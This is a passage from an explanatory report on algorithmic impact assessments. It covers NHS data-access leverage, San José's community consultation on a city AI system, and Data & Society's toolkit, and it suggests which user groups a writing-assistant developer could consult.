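The health service would also lose much of its bargaining power once it had handed over the data. The institute suggests repeating assessments, for instance after developers substantially change a model. It compares this to how medical devices are monitored, with hospitals reporting problems once a product is in use. It admits it is unclear how to keep such a system going over the long term.

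The institute held that some public participation is better than none. It left open who should take part, who should pay for it, and how participants' conclusions should influence the design. It gave no example of a patient's comment that changed a product.

The institute published its article before the trial had produced any results. The article is therefore evidence of a promising design, but it does not report that any company lost access to data or altered a product to get it. The institute wanted extensive trials before AIAs became established practice or law.

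Developers of writing assistants can train their models without health records, so a rule about training data would give the NHS little influence over them. But a hospital controls what an assistant can read once it is installed. The hospital could first let the assistant use only published guidance, then letters without names, and finally patients' files. If the developer ignored a finding that the assistant misstated doses, the hospital could refuse to move to the next stage.

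This would not protect people who use the assistant privately. Each of them gives the developer access to their mailbox by accepting its terms, and nobody negotiates for them as a group.

### Finding participants among millions of users

In San José, the concerns raised depended heavily on who took part. The residents who spoke to Data & Society's lab mostly worked on immigrants' rights, and many of them worried about enforcement. In February 2025 the city held two webinars aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs. Arias, of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supports the project, reports that the city then put more emphasis on bike lanes because of feedback. This was another design change that came from consultation, but cyclists were likely to ask for it.

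Organisations may also give consultation too much credit. Arias presents face blurring as a response to residents' privacy concerns, but the city had already promised it in its rules by April 2024, before the webinars. In a survey, residents were comfortable with the AI only if humans oversaw it. Arias nevertheless describes a future version in which nobody needs to verify what the AI sees.

Complaints are a poor substitute for inviting people to take part. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, by a fellow working with San José, notes that the city's reporting service shows where people complain but not where all the problems are. Some communities may not report anything. A writing assistant's support inbox likewise shows only the problems people report.

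Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) provides a practical format based on 18 months of pilots. It is mainly for city staff, but also for product teams in companies. The team holds two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation, one to explain how AI works and the other to present the system and ask about people's hopes and concerns. The toolkit recommends paying the organisations, giving participants gift cards, and providing interpreters and childcare. It also recommends publishing the final report and sharing it with participants.

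The method can work for products that generate text. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes two other pilots, one on support for survivors of gender-based violence and one with a commercial wellness company. Participants warned that survivors might relive their trauma and that users might become dependent on wellness chatbots. They did not need technical expertise to question whether automation was appropriate. In this summary, the lab does not say whether either product changed.

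A writing assistant has no equivalent of a council district, so its developer would have to look for participants in other ways. Suppose the company in the invented example held sessions with 12 groups of 15 people. If a problem affected one user in 1,000 and the company picked the 180 participants at random, there would be only about a one-in-six chance that any of them had experienced it. The company should therefore choose groups that are likely to notice particular problems:

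| Whom to invite | Where to find them | What they might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who write in a second language | Language schools and migrant associations | Corrections that change the meaning |
| Employees whose managers write about them | Unions and works councils | Harsher performance reviews |
| People who receive official letters | Benefits and housing advice services | Reasons for a refusal that do not match the case |
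| Writers with dyslexia or poor eyesight | Disability organisations | Changes that are hard to spot on the screen |

These sessions would show what can go wrong, but not how often. The toolkit's method does not measure a system's effects, so the company would still need to test the system on thousands of texts. The participants' examples could help the company choose those texts.

The participants would also need some influence over a company that ignored them. Unions and works councils are the most promising source of this, because some can negotiate with the employers who buy the product. Large customers could agree to receive the participants' findings directly and refuse to renew their contracts until the company had fixed each serious problem or publicly explained why it had not. Users of the free version would also benefit if the company made the same changes for everyone.
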